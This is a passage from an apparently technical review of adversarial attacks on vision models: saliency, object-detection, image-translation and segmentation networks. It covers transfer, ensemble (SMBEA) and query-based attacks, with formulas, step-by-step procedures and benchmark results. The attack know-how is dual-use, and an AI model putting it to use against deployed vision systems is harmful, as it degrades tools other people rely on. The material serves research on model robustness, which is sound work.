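*Adversarial Attack Against Deep Saliency Models Powered by Non-Redundant Priors* (Che, Borji and colleagues, 2021) combines surrogate models with queries to the target. The attack first uses some surrogates to generate sparse perturbations. As in the 2019 method, the loss is computed on a hidden layer, but it penalises only the activations that correspond to the salient regions of the image. The attack then searches along the directions of these perturbations for a change that damages the target's predictions.

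The attacker cannot compute the target's gradient but can estimate the slope of its loss in a given direction. Let t be the target model, u a direction taken from a surrogate, and h a small number. The slope is approximately

[L(t(x + hu), y) − L(t(x), y)] / h

Each slope estimate requires the target's output for one altered image and for the clean image, though the attacker can reuse the clean image's output. The attacker then multiplies each direction by its slope and adds the results to estimate the target's gradient. Estimating the gradient one value at a time would take about 150,000 queries for a 224 × 224-pixel colour image, so using a few well-chosen directions saves many queries.

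A four-pixel example shows what the queries add. Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 1, −2, 1), which the attacker doesn't know, and two surrogates give the directions (1, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the two directions gives (1, 0, 1, −1). Moving the pixels by ε times this sum changes the target's loss by ε(3 − 2 − 1) = 0, so pure transfer fails.

With three queries, the attacker finds that the slope is 2 in the first direction and −2 in the second. The estimated gradient is then (2, 0, −2, −2), and a step of size ε along its signs raises the loss by ε(3 + 2 − 1) = 4ε. Full access to the target would have given 7ε. The attacker learns from the queries that the third pixel should become darker instead of brighter, but can't correct the fourth because the only direction that includes it also changes the first pixel. The second pixel stays unchanged because neither surrogate indicated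 a change there, which is how the method keeps the perturbation sparse.

As the example shows, this kind of attack can succeed even when the surrogates' perturbations would not have transferred. Its results are therefore weak evidence about pure transfer, although the method is black-box and uses surrogates. The same caution applies to the benchmark in the 2021 paper, which tests 18 deep saliency models against 16 attacks in white-box and black-box settings. Che and colleagues describe it as the first robustness benchmark for saliency models, and conclude that their own method offers the best trade-off between damage and unnecessary changes to the image.

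### Salient object detection

Transfer results are more detailed for salient object detection. In their survey of the field, Wang and colleagues attacked three models (SRM, DGRL and PiCANet) with a modified version of DAG, an attack designed for segmentation. They then tested each model on the adversarial images made to attack the other two. The test set had 1,800 images, 300 from each of six datasets.

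They scored the predictions with the F-measure, which combines precision P (the share of pixels marked as object that really belong to it) and recall R (the share of the object's pixels that the model finds). The usual version gives more weight to precision:

F = 1.3PR / (0.3P + R)

A perfect mask scores 1. Because the models return values between 0 and 1, someone has to choose a threshold that turns the output into a mask. Wang and colleagues report the maximum F-measure, which is the score at the best threshold:

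| Attack made on | SRM | DGRL | PiCANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.848 |
| SRM | 0.263 | 0.780 | 0.842 |
| DGRL | 0.778 | 0.248 | 0.844 |
| PiCANet | 0.772 | 0.799 | 0.253 |

White-box attacks, each made for the model it targeted, lowered scores by 0.55 to 0.60. Attacks transferred from another model lowered them by at most 0.051 and had almost no effect on PiCANet. The transferred losses were only about 1–9% of the white-box loss on the same target, even though the attacker had the advantage that all three models were trained on the same 10,553 images.

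Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' gradients may be orthogonal, as Liu and colleagues found for classifiers. Wang's group didn't measure the gradients, but shares this small are roughly what one would expect from orthogonal gradients.

The perturbations were also tiny, averaging about 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255. In the survey's tests on the same images, random noise with a variance of 0.01, which has a typical size of about 25 steps, lowered the score of SRM by 0.025, DGRL by 0.050 and PiCANet by 0.014. For SRM and DGRL, a transferred perturbation did about as much damage as random noise more than twenty times its size. The models did share some weaknesses, but attacks with perturbations this small could exploit them only to a limited extent.

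### Larger perturbations

*LeNo*, a later study of a defence for salient object detectors, contains a transfer test with a much larger budget. Wang, Wan and Tang, in *LeNo* (2023), ran PGD with a bound of 20, apparently on the 0–255 scale, following the earlier defence *ROSA* (2019). They made the adversarial images on GateNet alone and gave them to three other models, with these results on three datasets (F-measure on clean images, then on attacked ones):

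| Model | ECSSD | HKU-IS | DUTS-TE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GateNet (surrogate) | 0.94 → 0.27 | 0.94 → 0.31 | 0.89 → 0.21 |
| PiCANet | 0.88 → 0.68 | 0.87 → 0.73 | 0.80 → 0.59 |
| PFSNet | 0.95 → 0.59 | 0.94 → 0.69 | 0.89 → 0.52 |
| EDNet | 0.95 → 0.44 | 0.94 → 0.54 | 0.89 → 0.37 |

PiCANet, which the transferred attacks in the survey barely affected, lost 0.14 to 0.21 here. EDNet lost 0.41 to 0.52, nearly as much as in a white-box attack. Distortion alone probably doesn't explain these losses, because PiCANet lost only 0.014 in the survey under random noise stronger than a bound of 20 allows.

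The two studies used different attacks, surrogates and images, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the perturbation budget. But the difference in their results fits Liu and colleagues' finding that classifiers' shared weaknesses are much easier to exploit with large perturbations. The claim that attacks on salient object detectors don't transfer holds only for the small perturbations in the survey.

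Wang, Wan and Tang ran a similar test on models that take a depth map along with the photograph. They made the attacks on BBSNet and left the depth maps clean. CoNet lost 0.07 to 0.12 and MobileSal lost 0.15 to 0.18. The clean depth map may have protected these models by giving them a usable outline of the object. Wang, Wan and Tang suggest the differences between targets may depend on how closely each one's architecture resembles the surrogate's, though they didn't test this.

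### Shared backbones and transformers

Camouflaged object detection provides a better test of architecture. In this task, a model outlines an animal or object that blends into its background, and the output has the same form as in salient object detection. In *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built models on five backbones pretrained on ImageNet, all with the same type of decoder, the part that turns features into a mask. ResNet-50 and VGG are convolutional, while ViT, PVTv2 and Swin are transformers, which use attention to relate different parts of the image to each other.

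The surrogates were trained on one dataset and the targets on another, so even a surrogate and target with the same backbone were separate models. The table gives the results of an iterative attack with momentum and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. CC here is the correlation between the predicted mask and the correct one.

| Target's backbone | Clean | Attack made on ViT | Attack made on ResNet-50 |
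|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.781 | 0.287 | 0.721 |
| PVTv2 | 0.797 | 0.562 | 0.701 |
| Swin | 0.759 | 0.574 | 0.683 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.681 | 0.451 | 0.269 |
| VGG | 0.644 | 0.368 | 0.447 |

The attack did far more damage when the surrogate and target had the same backbone (losses of 0.41 to 0.49) than when their backbones differed (0.06 to 0.28). Two pixel-to-pixel models that start from the same pretrained weights therefore seem to share many weaknesses, even after training on different images. An attacker who correctly guesses which public backbone a developer used gains a large advantage.

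*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) found a similar but weaker pattern in models that label how land has changed between two aerial or satellite images. Most perturbations lost most of their effect on other models. The strongest transfer was from CPGNet to BGSNet, which share a PVTv2 encoder, and it scored 26.59% on the study's measure of damage. The reverse direction scored only 12.76%, so a shared encoder doesn't make two models equally good surrogates for each other.

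These results seem at odds with the weak transfer between single-stream and multi-stream versions of one gaze model. The difference may come from the sparser perturbations in the 2019 experiment or from the change in how the target processes the image. Testing both versions against a stronger attack at several perturbation budgets would separate these explanations, but no one has done this.

Which surrogate works better depends on the attack. In the table, ViT looks like the better surrogate for every target that has neither ViT nor ResNet-50 as its backbone. But Li and colleagues also tried a method that disrupts the hidden features it estimates to be most important, and with it, attacks made on ResNet-50 reduced PVTv2 to 0.646, while attacks made on ViT reduced it only to 0.741.

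Their own attack doesn't use a segmentation model as a surrogate. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and which they trained to work both with and without a mask as a guide. Such a model estimates the direction in which an image x becomes more probable. By Bayes' rule,

∇ₓ log p(y | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | y) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

where y is the correct mask. The first term on the right comes from running the diffusion model with the mask and the second from running it without. Their difference shows how to change the image so that the correct mask fits it better, and the attacker moves the pixels the opposite way.

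Li and colleagues tested this attack on salient object detectors without querying them. CC fell by about 0.06 for the three transformer models (from 0.896 to 0.839 for ViT). It fell further for the convolutional models, from 0.842 to 0.716 for ResNet-50 and from 0.811 to 0.636 for VGG. Allowing 100 queries roughly doubled most of these drops. The transformers were also more accurate on clean images, and a single attack can't establish that they are safer in general.

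### Recent gaze models

The gaze models in the 2019 experiments are now old. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) notes that all high-performing saliency models since deep learning arrived have reused features from other vision tasks. Most are still convolutional, but some newer ones use transformers, and the paper's own model combines both kinds of backbone.

No published work appears to test whether attacks transfer between these newer gaze models, or from older ones to them. The results for camouflaged objects give some reason to expect transfer between gaze models with the same backbone, although attacks may affect gaze maps differently from masks because gaze maps have no object boundaries. Some developers have also pretrained a gaze model on the averaged predictions of earlier top models, which might pass on some of those models' weaknesses, but this too is a guess.

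Recent attacks on systems that predict gaze have used other methods. Doshisha University's *Enhancing Automatic Image Cropping Models with Advanced Adversarial Techniques* describes a 2024 attack that makes automatic cropping tools keep the wrong part of a picture. The white-box version uses gradients to alter the gaze map that guides the crop. According to the title Doshisha University gives for the paper, the black-box version uses Bayesian optimisation, a search that is normally guided by the target's own outputs and so counts as query-based. In *Follow My Eyes*, Romero, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of attack, planting a hidden trigger in the training data of models that predict the sequence of a viewer's fixations.

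## How does an ensemble attack on saliency models work, and what did it achieve?

The perturbations that barely transferred between gaze models in 2019 were each made using a single surrogate. Later that year, Che and colleagues attacked many surrogates, a few at a time, with their Serial-Mini-Batch-Ensemble-Attack (SMBEA), published at AAAI in 2020. An attack on 20 surrogates cut the correlation between human gaze and the predictions of SALICON, an unseen gaze model, by more than half. But the attack also used larger perturbations and more steps as it worked through more surrogates, so the result isn't due to the number of surrogates alone.

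An ordinary ensemble attack computes gradients on all its surrogates at every step, so GPU memory limits how many it can use. According to Che and colleagues, the leading ensemble attacks of the time used fewer than eight surrogates. SMBEA loads four surrogates, attacks them for up to 20 steps, and then uses the altered image as the starting point for attacking the next four. Che and colleagues chose batches of four to balance transfer against memory use.

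The procedure is modeled on training a neural network with small batches of images. Training usually goes through the data many times, but SMBEA uses each batch of surrogates only once, so the perturbation could lose its effect on earlier surrogates as it adapts to later ones. Much of the method is meant to prevent this.

### The loss for one batch

SMBEA is a targeted attack, and the attacker picks the guide image G at random. Let x be the clean photograph, x′ the current adversarial example, y the correct map for G, and f₁ to f₄ the surrogates. The loss on their outputs is

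L_out = D(Σ wₙfₙ(x′), y) + λ₁ · d(x, x′)

where the weights wₙ add up to 1, D measures the difference between two maps, and d is the average size of the perturbation. For image translation, D includes a VGG loss, which compares two pictures by the activations they produce in a VGG classifier.

The attack averages the four maps before comparing the result with the guide's map, so errors can cancel. If the guide's map has a value of 0.5 at some pixel and two equally weighted surrogates return 0.9 and 0.1, their average matches it exactly although both surrogates are wrong. Averaging the surrogates' separate losses instead would avoid this, but Che and colleagues don't compare the two approaches.

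They add a second loss, computed on hidden layers:

L = L_out + λ₂ · KL(Σ uₙhₙ(x′), Σ uₙhₙ(G))

hₙ stands for the activations in a chosen layer of surrogate n, and the weights uₙ also add up to 1. Borji and colleagues had used a hidden-layer loss alone to attack one gaze model. SMBEA uses both losses, so the perturbation has to change the intermediate features as well as the final map.

The surrogates' hidden layers have different numbers of channels and different resolutions, so the attack can't add them up directly. Suppose that one surrogate's layer has 512 channels, another's has 256, and the attacker wants 64 from each. Che and colleagues tried three ways to make them match:

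- **Sampling** takes every eighth channel from the larger layer and every fourth from the smaller one.
- **Full averaging** averages all the channels in each layer, which leaves a single map per surrogate.
- **Group averaging** divides each layer into 64 groups, of eight channels in the larger layer and four in the smaller one, and averages within each group.

The attack then resizes the surrogates' maps to a common resolution, turns each into a probability distribution with a softmax, and adds them up.

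This addition is crude, because channels in different networks don't correspond. The fifth channel might respond to faces in one network and to horizontal edges in another. The loss is still useful, since it falls to zero if every surrogate's features for the altered photograph match its features for the guide image. Full averaging discards the most information, because it records where a layer is active but not which features are present there.

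Che and colleagues found that group averaging worked best and that deeper layers worked better than shallow ones. They measured this on the same four surrogates used to make the perturbations (GazeGAN, SAM-ResNet, SalGAN and an image translation network called Global pix2pix), so the result shows which version best fools models the attacker already has. It does not show which version transfers best to other models.

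### The update within a batch

To change the image, SMBEA uses Adam, an optimiser that developers normally use to train neural networks. It keeps the momentum attack's running average of gradients, mₜ, with μ₁ as its decay factor, and also a running average of their squares:

vₜ = μ₂ · vₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ₂) · gₜ²

Here gₜ is the gradient at step t divided by its L1 norm, and squaring applies to each value separately. Che and colleagues set μ₁ to 0.9 and μ₂ to 0.99. In the first batch, both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. The attack corrects for this by dividing mₜ by 1 − μ₁ᵗ and vₜ by 1 − μ₂ᵗ. With m̂ₜ and v̂ₜ as the corrected averages, the new image is

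xₜ = clip(xₜ₋₁ − α · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + 10⁻⁸))

where the step size α is 0.0002.

At the first step, m̂ₜ is just the gradient and √v̂ₜ is its absolute value, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by about α, as in a small FGSM step. The methods differ once a pixel's gradient changes sign between steps. Suppose the normalised gradient is +0.4 at the first step and −0.3 at the second. The momentum attack takes another full step in the original direction. With Adam, m̂ₜ is about 0.032 and v̂ₜ about 0.125 after the second step, so the pixel moves by only 0.032 / √0.125 ≈ 0.09 times the step size.

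Adam therefore changes pixels less when their gradients point in conflicting directions, and takes relatively large steps at pixels whose gradients are small but consistent. Che and colleagues wanted this because, with simpler optimisers, a small fraction of the pixels changed quickly and used up the budget while the rest changed slowly. They tried five optimisers and judged that Adam gave the best balance of transfer, visibility and speed.

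Although Adam already ignores the overall scale of the gradients, dividing by the L1 norm matters when the attack carries information from one batch to the next. Without this step, if the first four surrogates had gradients 100 times larger than the next four, the old averages would outweigh the new gradients.

A batch ends after 20 steps, or earlier if the average change to the image exceeds that batch's budget.

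### What the next batch inherits

The next batch starts from the altered image instead of the clean one, so the earlier surrogates contribute mainly through the existing perturbation. It also keeps part of both running averages, which Che and colleagues call "long-term" gradient memories. The average gradient starts at β₁ = 0.10 times its final value in the previous batch, and the average squared gradient starts at β₂ = 0.01 times its own.

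These fractions are small, but the correction for a zero start magnifies them. Let M be the previous batch's final average gradient. After t steps in the new batch, a fraction μ₁ᵗ of the inherited β₁M remains in mₜ, and the correction divides it by 1 − μ₁ᵗ. Che and colleagues thought that the resulting influence faded too fast, so they add β₁M again at every step:

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − μ₁ᵗ) + β₁M

The total weight on M is then

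β₁μ₁ᵗ / (1 − μ₁ᵗ) + β₁ = β₁ / (1 − μ₁ᵗ)

The same calculation works for the squared gradients, with β₂ and μ₂. Using the published settings, the previous batch's averages have these weights:

| Step in the new batch | Average gradient, SMBEA | Average gradient, without the extra term | Average squared gradient, SMBEA | Average squared gradient, without the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
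| 5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.045 |

The new gradients always have a total weight of 1, so the old average counts as much as the new gradient at step 1 and about a ninth as much by step 20. The extra term clearly changes the average gradient but changes the average squared gradient only slightly.

For example, suppose the first batch ended with an average gradient of 0.2 at some pixel and an average squared gradient of 0.01. The second batch's first gradient is −0.3, in the opposite direction. Without memory, the pixel would change by a full step in the new direction. With memory, the two averages become −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1 and 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and the pixel changes by only 0.1 / √0.10 ≈ 0.32 of a step, so the second batch is slower to undo the first batch's changes. If the new gradient stays at −0.3, the step grows to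 about 0.92 of full size by step 20.

The extra term deliberately tilts the estimate towards the previous batch, so it doesn't make the estimate unbiased, although Che and colleagues present it as a bias correction. The memory is also shorter than "long-term" suggests. By the end of the second batch, the running average retains only 0.9²⁰ × 0.10 ≈ 0.012 of the first batch's average gradient, so almost none of it carries over to the third batch. After that, the first four surrogates influence the attack only through the changes they have already made to the image.

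### A budget that grows

Each new batch may also change the image more than the last one could. Without this, the first batch might use up the whole budget and leave the later surrogates nothing to work with. Let T₁ be the first batch's budget. The rule that Che and colleagues print for batch i is

Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ + β₃ⁱ · T₁

with β₃ = 0.60. This doesn't reproduce the budgets in their results, which match an exponent of i − 1 instead. For saliency, the two versions give:

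| Batches | Exponent i (as printed) | Exponent i − 1 | Reported budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

With the exponent i − 1, the budget after three batches is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 times the first batch's. After five it is 2.31 times, and it can never exceed 2.5 times. The budgets for image translation fit the same pattern apart from rounding. Anyone who implemented the misprinted rule would be testing a weaker attack.

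### Results on SALICON

Che and colleagues started with 16 deep saliency models and made two variants of each, for a total of 48 models. In one variant, they replaced the ordinary convolutions with dilated ones, whose filters sample pixels spaced further apart. In the other, they used deformable convolutions, which learn where to sample. They report that the variants were about as accurate as the originals.

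The variants may have added less diversity than their number suggests, because each keeps most of its original's architecture. The theory of Yao and colleagues implies that extra surrogates help less when they depend on one another. The main results also use at most 20 of the 48 surrogates, in five batches.

The target was SALICON, and the test set was 1,000 photographs with saliency maps from the LSUN'17 dataset. On the clean photographs, SALICON's CC was 0.7748. The table shows how much each attack lowered it. All the attacks except random noise used ensembles, and all had the same budget within each column.

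| Attack | One batch (budget 0.034) | Three batches (0.066) | Five batches (0.078) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| PGD | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.051 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.076 | 0.212 | 0.245 |
| Momentum | 0.077 | 0.242 | 0.288 |
| Liu and colleagues' ensemble | 0.078 | 0.253 | 0.294 |
| SMBEA | 0.087 | 0.302 | 0.418 |

After five batches, SMBEA had reduced SALICON's CC to 0.357. This is slightly below the 0.38 that a central blob scores on MIT300, although the two image sets are not directly comparable.

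The loss of 0.418 is also close to what an attacker with access to the model could achieve. In the earlier white-box test by Borji and colleagues, a targeted attack lowered SALICON's CC by 0.469. The white-box perturbations were sparser and fainter, so the similar losses don't imply that SMBEA is nearly as efficient. SMBEA's result does show that the weak transfer in the 2019 experiment was not inherent to gaze models.

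With one batch, PGD lowers CC by only 0.002, while the other four methods in the table lower it by 0.076 to 0.087. Of those four, Carlini and Wagner's attack, Liu and colleagues' attack and SMBEA use Adam, which averages gradients over time, as the momentum attack also does. PGD did much better on image translation, where it roughly equalled Carlini and Wagner's attack. Its near-total failure on SALICON may therefore mean that its settings suited that task badly, and it is a poor baseline for judging SMBEA.

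Liu and colleagues' attack is a more demanding comparison because, in their original work on classifiers, it also used Adam and gave every surrogate equal weight. SMBEA mainly adds the hidden-layer loss, the serial batches and the memory.

### Results on image translation

Che and colleagues ran the same comparison on three image translation datasets, using 1,000 image pairs from Cityscapes, 400 from Facades and 1,000 from Google Satellite. The targets were versions of pix2pix, a network trained on paired examples to convert one kind of image into another, and of its higher-resolution successor, pix2pixHD. The table shows the rise in mean squared error after five batches.

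| | Cityscapes | Facades | Google Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | pix2pix U-Net | Global pix2pixHD | Local pix2pixHD |
| Error on clean images | 0.0139 | 0.0521 | 0.0255 |
| Random noise | +0.0011 | +0.0013 | +0.0011 |
| PGD | +0.0174 | +0.0166 | +0.0099 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | +0.0173 | +0.0168 | +0.0096 |
| Momentum | +0.0227 | +0.0178 | +0.0113 |
| Liu and colleagues' ensemble | +0.0230 | +0.0184 | +0.0116 |
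| SMBEA | +0.0264 | +0.0275 | +0.0145 |

SMBEA nearly tripled the error on Cityscapes, from 0.0139 to 0.0403, which raised the typical error per value from about 0.12 to 0.20. On the other two datasets, the error rose by a little over half. The budgets were 0.024 to 0.028 after five batches, much smaller than those for saliency.

Che and colleagues chose β₁, β₂ and β₃ by trying different values on Cityscapes and LSUN'17, which also supply two of the four tests. They don't say which models they attacked in this search. If they tuned SMBEA against the models it was later tested on, its scores on those two tests would be too high. But SMBEA also came first on Facades and Google Satellite, where they did no such search.

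### The online systems and the ablations

For a more realistic test, Che and colleagues gave adversarial images to SALICON and DeepGaze II, two online systems that predict saliency for any picture a visitor uploads. They call these systems real-world applications, though both were research demonstrations rather than commercial products.

The evidence consists of example pictures. As the number of batches grows, the maps from both systems shift towards the guide image's map. For DeepGaze II there are no scores or success counts, so the pictures show that the attack can work on that system but not how often.

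These pictures compare SMBEA with an ensemble version of PGD, which fails on both online systems. PGD was by far the weakest of the ensemble attacks on SALICON, so its failure doesn't show that SMBEA was needed. Liu and colleagues' attack or the momentum attack might have worked too. Che and colleagues compare SMBEA with the momentum attack in another set of pictures, covering several tasks, where SMBEA's outputs look more like the guide's.

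Removing parts of SMBEA in tests on the online SALICON system showed that both averaging gradients within a batch and carrying memory between batches made the attack transfer better. This comparison is more informative than the one with other methods, because each version had the same budget at the same batch number. The hidden-layer loss was tested only on the surrogates.

SMBEA also damaged two saliency models that had been through adversarial training, a defence in which a model learns from attacked images.

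### Surrogates, steps and budget

The improvement from one batch to five can't be credited to the extra surrogates alone, because three things grow together:

| Batches | Surrogates | Maximum steps | Saliency budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 12 | 60 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.078 |

The rival attacks give some idea of what a larger budget does. Between the first column of the results and the last, the loss of CC from Liu and colleagues' attack rose from 0.078 to 0.294. Any extra advantage from SMBEA's design should appear as a growing lead over that attack. The table below shows how much more damage SMBEA did than Liu and colleagues' attack did at each stage:

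| Dataset | One batch | Three batches | Five batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN'17 (SALICON) | 12% | 19% | 42% |
| Cityscapes | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| Facades | 20% | 39% | 49% |
| Google Satellite | 10% | 30% | 25% |

With one batch, SMBEA uses only four surrogates and has no memory from earlier batches, so its 10–25% lead probably comes from the hidden-layer loss. With more batches, the lead grows on three of the datasets but shrinks on Cityscapes, so adding batches seems to help in most cases, but not reliably.

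Even the growing leads are hard to explain, because Che and colleagues state that the rival attacks had the same budget but not how many surrogates they used. If the rivals also had 20 surrogates at the last stage, the lead reflects a better way of combining them. If they had only four, or the usual number at the time (fewer than eight), the lead may just reflect having more models to attack. Running Liu and colleagues' attack on the same 20 surrogates, even slowly, would have settled the question.

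### How similar the surrogates were to the target

A transfer attack is easier when a surrogate closely resembles the target. Che and colleagues name only four of the 16 original saliency models, so it is unclear whether a version of SALICON was among them. They also don't say whether they removed variants of a target from its set of surrogates. A copy of SALICON with dilated convolutions would be a different network but might share many of SALICON's weaknesses.

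SALICON is built on the pretrained classifier VGG-16, and so is the encoder of at least one named surrogate, SalGAN. In the later tests on camouflaged objects, attacks did far more damage when the surrogate and target had the same backbone. SMBEA's success on SALICON may therefore depend partly on this similarity, and would be harder to repeat against a model whose backbone none of the surrogates share.

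The same uncertainty affects image translation. Global pix2pixHD and Local pix2pixHD are coarser and more detailed versions of the same design, so each would be an unusually good surrogate for the other.

### Whether the attack could spend its budget

The published step size is too small to reach the published saliency budget in twenty steps. With Adam, each step moves a colour value by about 0.0002 when its gradient is consistent, and less when it isn't, so twenty steps can change it by about 0.004. The budget for the first saliency batch is 0.034, more than eight times as much.

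Part of the gap may come from how Che and colleagues measure the perturbation. They divide its L1 norm by the number of pixels, and each pixel has three colour values. If they add the changes to all three values before dividing, 20 steps could produce an average perturbation of up to about 0.012. That would be enough for the first image translation batches, whose budgets are 0.010 to 0.012, but is only about a third of the saliency budget.

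The memory makes later steps slightly larger. With a perfectly consistent gradient, each later batch could move a value by about 0.0047, for a total of 0.023 after five batches. Adding up the three colour values in each pixel gives about 0.07, compared with a reported budget of 0.078. But reaching that total would require nearly every value in the image to move in one direction for all 100 steps, which is very unlikely with 20 different surrogates.

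One plausible explanation is that Che and colleagues used a larger step size for saliency than the one they published, in which case other researchers can't reproduce the attack from the description alone. Another is that the reported budgets are upper limits that SMBEA never reached. Its perturbations would then be fainter than the reported budgets imply, and the comparison with other attacks would depend on how much of its budget each attack used.

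The result for random noise fits the second explanation, though only loosely. Gaussian noise with an average change of 0.078 per value has a variance of about 0.01. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, noise of that strength lowered the scores of salient object detectors by 0.014 to 0.050, but noise at SMBEA's five-batch budget lowered SALICON's CC by only 0.0003. Gaze maps are smooth and may tolerate noise better than object masks. The noise added to SALICON's inputs could also have been weaker than the stated budget.

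The attack's budget appears to allow an average change of 0.078 per colour value, or about 20 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. This is large, since the common L-infinity limit allows no value to change by more than eight steps.

### Damage without proof of control

Che and colleagues scored SMBEA only against the correct map, so their figures don't show how closely the predictions followed the guide. A lower CC with the correct map could mean that the prediction now resembles the guide's map, has collapsed into a blob in the middle, or has become a blurred mixture of the original and the guide.

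A rough calculation suggests that the attack didn't fully copy the guide's map. Suppose that the human maps for two random photographs share only a bias towards the centre, and that each has a CC of 0.38 with a central blob, as on MIT300. Their CC with each other would then be about 0.38 × 0.38 ≈ 0.14. A perfect targeted attack would lower SALICON's CC to about that level, whereas SMBEA left it at 0.357. Maps in LSUN'17 may share a stronger centre bias, which would narrow the gap. Reporting CC with the guide's map would have shown directly how closely the attack copied it.

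The example pictures show maps moving towards the guide map, so the attack has some control over the output. The 0.418 loss may understate how much damage the method could do, because an attacker who only wanted to spoil the map would not have to aim for a guide map that partly overlaps with the correct one. Che and colleagues describe this untargeted version as a straightforward extension but give no results for it.

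### Later ensemble attacks

*SMGEA* (Che, Borji and colleagues, 2022) is an extended journal version of the conference paper, with 15 pages instead of nine. The new name replaces "mini-batch" with "minigroup", and the subtitle still mentions long-term gradient memories. All the numbers above come from the conference version.

Later research on ensembles has mainly used image classifiers, and several groups have returned to the problems SMBEA tried to solve. In *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) also liken an ensemble attack to training a model. They argue that the gradients of different surrogates vary so much that the attack can end up at a poor solution. Their method reduces this variation, and on ImageNet it transferred better than existing ensemble attacks. SMBEA's memory has a similar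 purpose, since it keeps each new batch from changing the image too sharply in its own direction.

Tang (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, objects that earlier methods mostly suppress the differences between surrogates, although those differences help an attack transfer. Tang's method also works through small batches of surrogates, but it adjusts their weights during the attack. In Tang's tests, existing ensemble attacks were much less effective when the models were of mixed types.

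The two positions are partly compatible, since an attacker can want surrogates with different quirks and still look for a direction that works against all of them. SMBEA's fixed order is a weakness under both positions, because surrogates in the first batch never contribute gradients alongside those in the last.

Another method carries over momentum without working through batches of surrogates. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) describes an attack that builds up momentum in preliminary steps, then uses it to start the real attack from the clean image. SMBEA keeps both the momentum and the altered image. Combined with other techniques and using an ensemble of only four classifiers, the 2022 attack had an average success rate of over 98.6%. This suggests that a large collection of surrogates isn't always necessary, although classifiers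 are a different problem from gaze models.

Some later work on image translation abandoned pure transfer. *Attack As the Best Defense*, from 2021, describes a black-box attack that estimates the target's gradient. To protect themselves, people would apply the perturbation to their photographs before publishing them, so that tools for making deepfakes or fake nudes would return the picture unchanged. A pure transfer attack would suit this use well because someone posting a photograph can't know which tool an abuser will choose, but it would have to work on untested tools.

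## Why did early attacks on segmentation models transfer poorly?

In 2017 and 2018, three groups found that perturbations made on one segmentation model usually had little effect on another. Some of their attacks made only very faint changes to the image, some overfitted to one image scale, and others aimed for one exact wrong output. In 2021, an attack that resized the image at every step transferred well between similar kinds of models. The poor transfer in the early results was therefore due more to the attacks than to segmentation models.

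### The DAG attack

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). The attack gives every pixel a wrong label to aim for and keeps changing the image until the surrogate no longer labels any pixel correctly. For segmentation, it works as follows:

1. Pair each class with a random wrong class, so that, for example, every dog pixel gets the label "train".
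2. Run the surrogate and list the pixels that it still labels correctly.
3. For each listed pixel, subtract the wrong class's score from the correct class's score. Add up these margins and compute the gradient of the total with respect to the image.
4. Scale the gradient so that its largest entry is 0.5 (on the 0–255 colour scale), and subtract it from the image to shrink the margins.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is empty or the attack has taken 200 steps.

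Suppose the surrogate gives a car pixel scores of 5 for car, 4 for road and 1 for sky, and DAG has paired car with sky, for a margin of 5 − 1 = 4. A few steps later, the scores might be 3.9, 4.0 and 2.5. The surrogate now labels the pixel as road, so DAG drops it from the list even though sky never had the highest score. The paired label sets the direction of the attack, but any wrong label counts as a success, so DAG is untargeted in practice.

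DAG needed 54 steps on average to fool a VGG-based model, and its perturbations were tiny, typically about 0.4 per colour value on the 0–255 scale, judging by the figures Xie and colleagues report. They were this small partly because DAG stops targeting a pixel once the surrogate gets it wrong. PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss keeps pushing such pixels past the surrogate's decision boundary, which probably helps with transfer because the target's boundary may lie a little further away.

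### Transfer between architectures

Xie and colleagues tested DAG on 736 images from PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. They made perturbations on fully convolutional networks (FCNs), an early type of segmentation model, with either AlexNet or VGG-16 as the backbone. The targets included two versions of DeepLab, a more accurate design that uses dilated convolutions. The table gives each target's mIoU in per cent:

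| Attack made on | FCN-AlexNet | FCN-VGG | FCN-VGG, larger training set | DeepLab-VGG | DeepLab-ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 48.04 | 65.49 | 67.09 | 70.72 | 76.11 |
| FCN-AlexNet | 3.98 | 64.82 | 66.54 | 70.18 | 75.45 |
| FCN-VGG | 46.21 | 4.09 | 16.36 | 45.16 | 73.98 |
| Both perturbations added together | 4.83 | 4.23 | 17.59 | 43.95 | 73.26 |

Perturbations transferred well between two FCNs with the same design but different training sets. They also transferred fairly well from FCN-VGG to DeepLab-VGG, which lost 36% of its accuracy. The ResNet version of DeepLab lost less than 3%.

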